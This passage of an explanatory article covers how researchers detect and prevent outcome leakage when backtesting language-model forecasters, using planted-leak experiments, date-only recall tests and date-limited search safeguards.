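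Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by creating leakage themselves. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on 95 million tokens that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both copies, except that one copy's reports gave the true outcomes and the other's had them removed. For each question, they randomly chose how many times to repeat the reports, between 0 and 64.

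The more often the first copy had read an outcome, the larger its advantage. The advantage was about zero for questions with no reports, 0.01 after one report, 0.04 after sixteen and 0.063 after 64. Among questions with 64 reports, it ranged from 0.010 for the easiest fifth to 0.128 for the hardest fifth.

The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had read outcomes and 0.012 for the copy that had not, so the method detected the leak. But the leak had actually inflated scores by only 0.024 on average. Because 83% of the outcomes in the reports were "No", the first copy had also learned to favour "No", which lowered its scores on later questions and enlarged the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as a sign of contamination around a date, not as the amount to subtract from a score.

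### Results for GPT-4o and newer models

Zhang and Stadie tested gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version in the Biden–Xi experiment, on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. They compared it with models whose cutoffs fall in 2025. GPT-4o's relative success rate dropped by 9 percentage points at October 2023, with no significant drop at five later dates between April and December 2024. This fits its stated cutoff, but they compared problems from the 160 days before and after each date, so the test can't distinguish a cutoff in October from one in mid-November. The test also covers only programming problems, and a model's knowledge of the news may end at a different time.

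Among newer models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear drop in a model's advantage at its cutoff. They compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts in ForecastBench that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 of the 399 questions came before the cutoff. In a comparison with models from other developers, the drop was only 0.034 and not significant.

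That comparison also found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs, but the tests could reliably detect only jumps of about 0.05 to 0.11. The leakage that Zhang and Stadie planted in their own model inflated its scores by 0.024 on average, so these tests could easily have missed a leak of that size.

### Asking about an outcome with only a date

A more direct test gives the model no information except the date, so it has no evidence from which to forecast. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models, for each of 100 quarters between 2000 and 2024, whether the first official estimate of US economic growth had been above or below 2%. They compared the probabilities of two one-word answers, so a model could not decline to answer.

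The researchers scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth higher than one with weak growth. Random guessing should give 0.5. To check this baseline, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text from before the end of a given year. The version trained on text through 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onward, which it can't have read about. They attribute such scores to what a model already associates with particular dates and eras.

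A score of 0.60 is therefore not evidence of memory. Arunkumar and colleagues compared seven ordinary open models with ChronoGPT, using a version for each quarter whose training data could not include the outcome. ChronoGPT scored 0.48 and the ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The difference remained significant for six of them after correction for multiple comparisons. The ordinary models are mostly larger, though, and none scored significantly higher than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT after the same correction. That version's training data could also have included the outcomes, so a difference in size may explain part of the results.

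A similar question did not work as a test of memory. When the researchers asked whether the US central bank had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, a model that could not know the answer scored 0.79. Without that comparison, a tester could have mistaken a high score for strong evidence of recall.

Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether memory improved actual forecasts. They had models read the central bank's statements and minutes, added the results to a statistical model of economic growth and measured the benefit of using a model that might remember the outcomes:

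premium = 100 × (error with ChronoGPT − error with the other model) ÷ error with ChronoGPT

The error is the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. Across eight models, the premium ranged from −0.9% to 3.4%. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only premiums of at least about 8.8% to 13.1%, so the result is inconclusive. A model can clearly remember outcomes in one test even when a comparison of forecasts is too small to show any effect.

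Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) developed a related check in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give a model only a firm, its stock-market ticker and a date, and measure how likely the model is to give any answer at all:

P(any answer) = 1 − P("unknown")

According to Arunkumar and colleagues, this probability drops sharply after the model's cutoff. The test takes little work because nobody has to grade the answers. But a model trained to decline questions about recent dates would show the same drop even if its training data continued for another month. Repeating the test with a later hinted cutoff would help check for this. If the drop moved to the hinted date, the test would be measuring the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

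### What each remedy excludes

Testers can try to prevent leakage instead of estimating it. The main options differ in how much leakage they prevent and in their drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it excludes | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some months after the stated cutoff | Outcomes from training text that runs slightly late | Outcomes from later training data or search results | Fewer questions, and a model with older knowledge |
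| Using only questions that resolve after the model's release | All outcomes in the model's parameters | Outcomes in search results | A longer wait, and few questions for a new model |
| Asking questions before anyone knows the outcome | Outcomes in both parameters and search results | Nothing about the outcome itself | Weeks or months of waiting, and no exact repeats |
| Training a model only on text up to a date | All later text, if the dates on the text are right | Later edits to text with an old date | A new model for each date, usually a small one |

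A buffer is the easiest method to use, but a tester has to guess how long it should be. Zhang and Stadie's 30-day buffer would cover a training collection that ended at the end of a month instead of the beginning, but it might not cover user data that a developer added half a year later.

The release date gives a firmer limit, but using it excludes about ten months of questions for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and less than two months for Claude Opus 5. Because the gap is shorter for recent models, this remedy is more practical for them than it was for FiveThirtyNine.

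Live questions are the only option in the table that also solves the search problem, since no website can report an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A live evaluation can still have other flaws, such as a prompt that includes the current market price, which a model can copy to score well. Researchers also can't rerun a live test under the same conditions, because the news and search results will have changed. An archive of the original forecasts, such as ForecastBench's, is still useful as a clean comparison for newer models.

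Models trained only on text up to a given date come closest to showing what a forecaster could have known then. DatedGPT is a set of twelve models with yearly training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Arunkumar and colleagues report that forecasts of share returns were better when a model's training period included the outcome. But the DatedGPT models have about 1.3 billion parameters and ChronoGPT's have about 1.55 billion, so their scores can't show how well a much larger commercial model would have forecast without later knowledge. Training a large model for this purpose would be expensive, and its training text would have to end before the date of the earliest question in the test.

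### Two designs that filter questions by cutoff

Many evaluations use past questions but remove those whose answers a model might already know. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models and 120 questions, removing for each model the questions that had opened before that model's stated cutoff. Without search tools, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all the questions correctly but 52.7% of those that remained.

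The published percentages fit 55 remaining questions, of which GPT-5.4 answered 29 correctly. In that case, it answered 54 of the 65 removed questions correctly, or 83%. This 30-point difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure leakage by itself, because the removed questions may have been easier and GPT-5.4 had more recent knowledge about them. GPT-4o could serve as a rough control, because its October 2023 cutoff comes before nearly all the questions. If it also did much better on the removed questions, they were probably easier.

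The same study shows how much search can raise accuracy when it returns later information. The six models averaged 58.7% accuracy without tools and 68.8% when they could search only articles from before the simulated forecast date. With access to the live web, where they could find the outcomes, they averaged 88.8%. A correct training cutoff is therefore not enough to prevent leakage if the search tool has no date limit.

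Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, combined several safeguards. They first admitted a question for a model only if:

T ≤ d < r

T is the model's stated training cutoff, d is the last day its searches may cover, and r is the day the question resolves. In their main test, d was the day before r. The evaluation software added the date limit to every search, so the model could not change it. A second model then checked each result for information from after d. It received the result and the date limit but not the question or the correct answer, so it could not pass on hints.

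Ma and colleagues used this system for 24,300 forecasts, with 27 model configurations answering 300 questions three times each. An audit found that 1.37% of the search results still contained leaks. That is low, but each forecast could include up to four searches with five results each. If leaks occurred independently at that rate, a forecast that used all 20 results would have about a 24% chance of including at least one:

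1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ ≈ 0.24

Real leaks probably cluster around certain questions, so fewer forecasts would contain one. The audit also covers only search results. OracleProto relies on the model's stated cutoff to account for what it learned in training, and Ma and colleagues describe this date as a practical substitute for the unknown true cutoff. The rule has no buffer, so it would allow a question that resolved one day after the stated cutoff. A tester could add a buffer of b days by requiring T + b ≤ d.

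### Using a hinted-cutoff check before a backtest

A hinted-cutoff check could help a tester choose that buffer. Before the backtest, the tester would apply the protocol for later hinted cutoffs to the first months after the stated cutoff. If the results suggested recall, they would start the backtest after the last month with signs of it, or use only questions from after the model's release. The check takes some preparation and a few thousand short API calls, far less than training a control model or waiting months for new events.

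Before FiveThirtyNine was announced, a few questions about late October and November 2023 could have exposed the problem with the cutoff. But they would not have revealed any updated articles the bot might have found through its search tool.

A model can also pass the check and still have an inflated score. In the earlier example, a partial memory raised the model's forecast for an event from 40% to 58%. If asked directly what happened, the model might decline or give a wrong answer, even with a hint. Yet the partial memory removed 51% of the error from its forecast. Li and colleagues' models showed a similar gap between what they wrote and how well they forecast.

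Several correct answers to unpredictable questions are enough to reject the stated cutoff for a backtest, but they don't show how much leakage would have inflated the scores. A lack of correct answers doesn't justify shortening the buffer.
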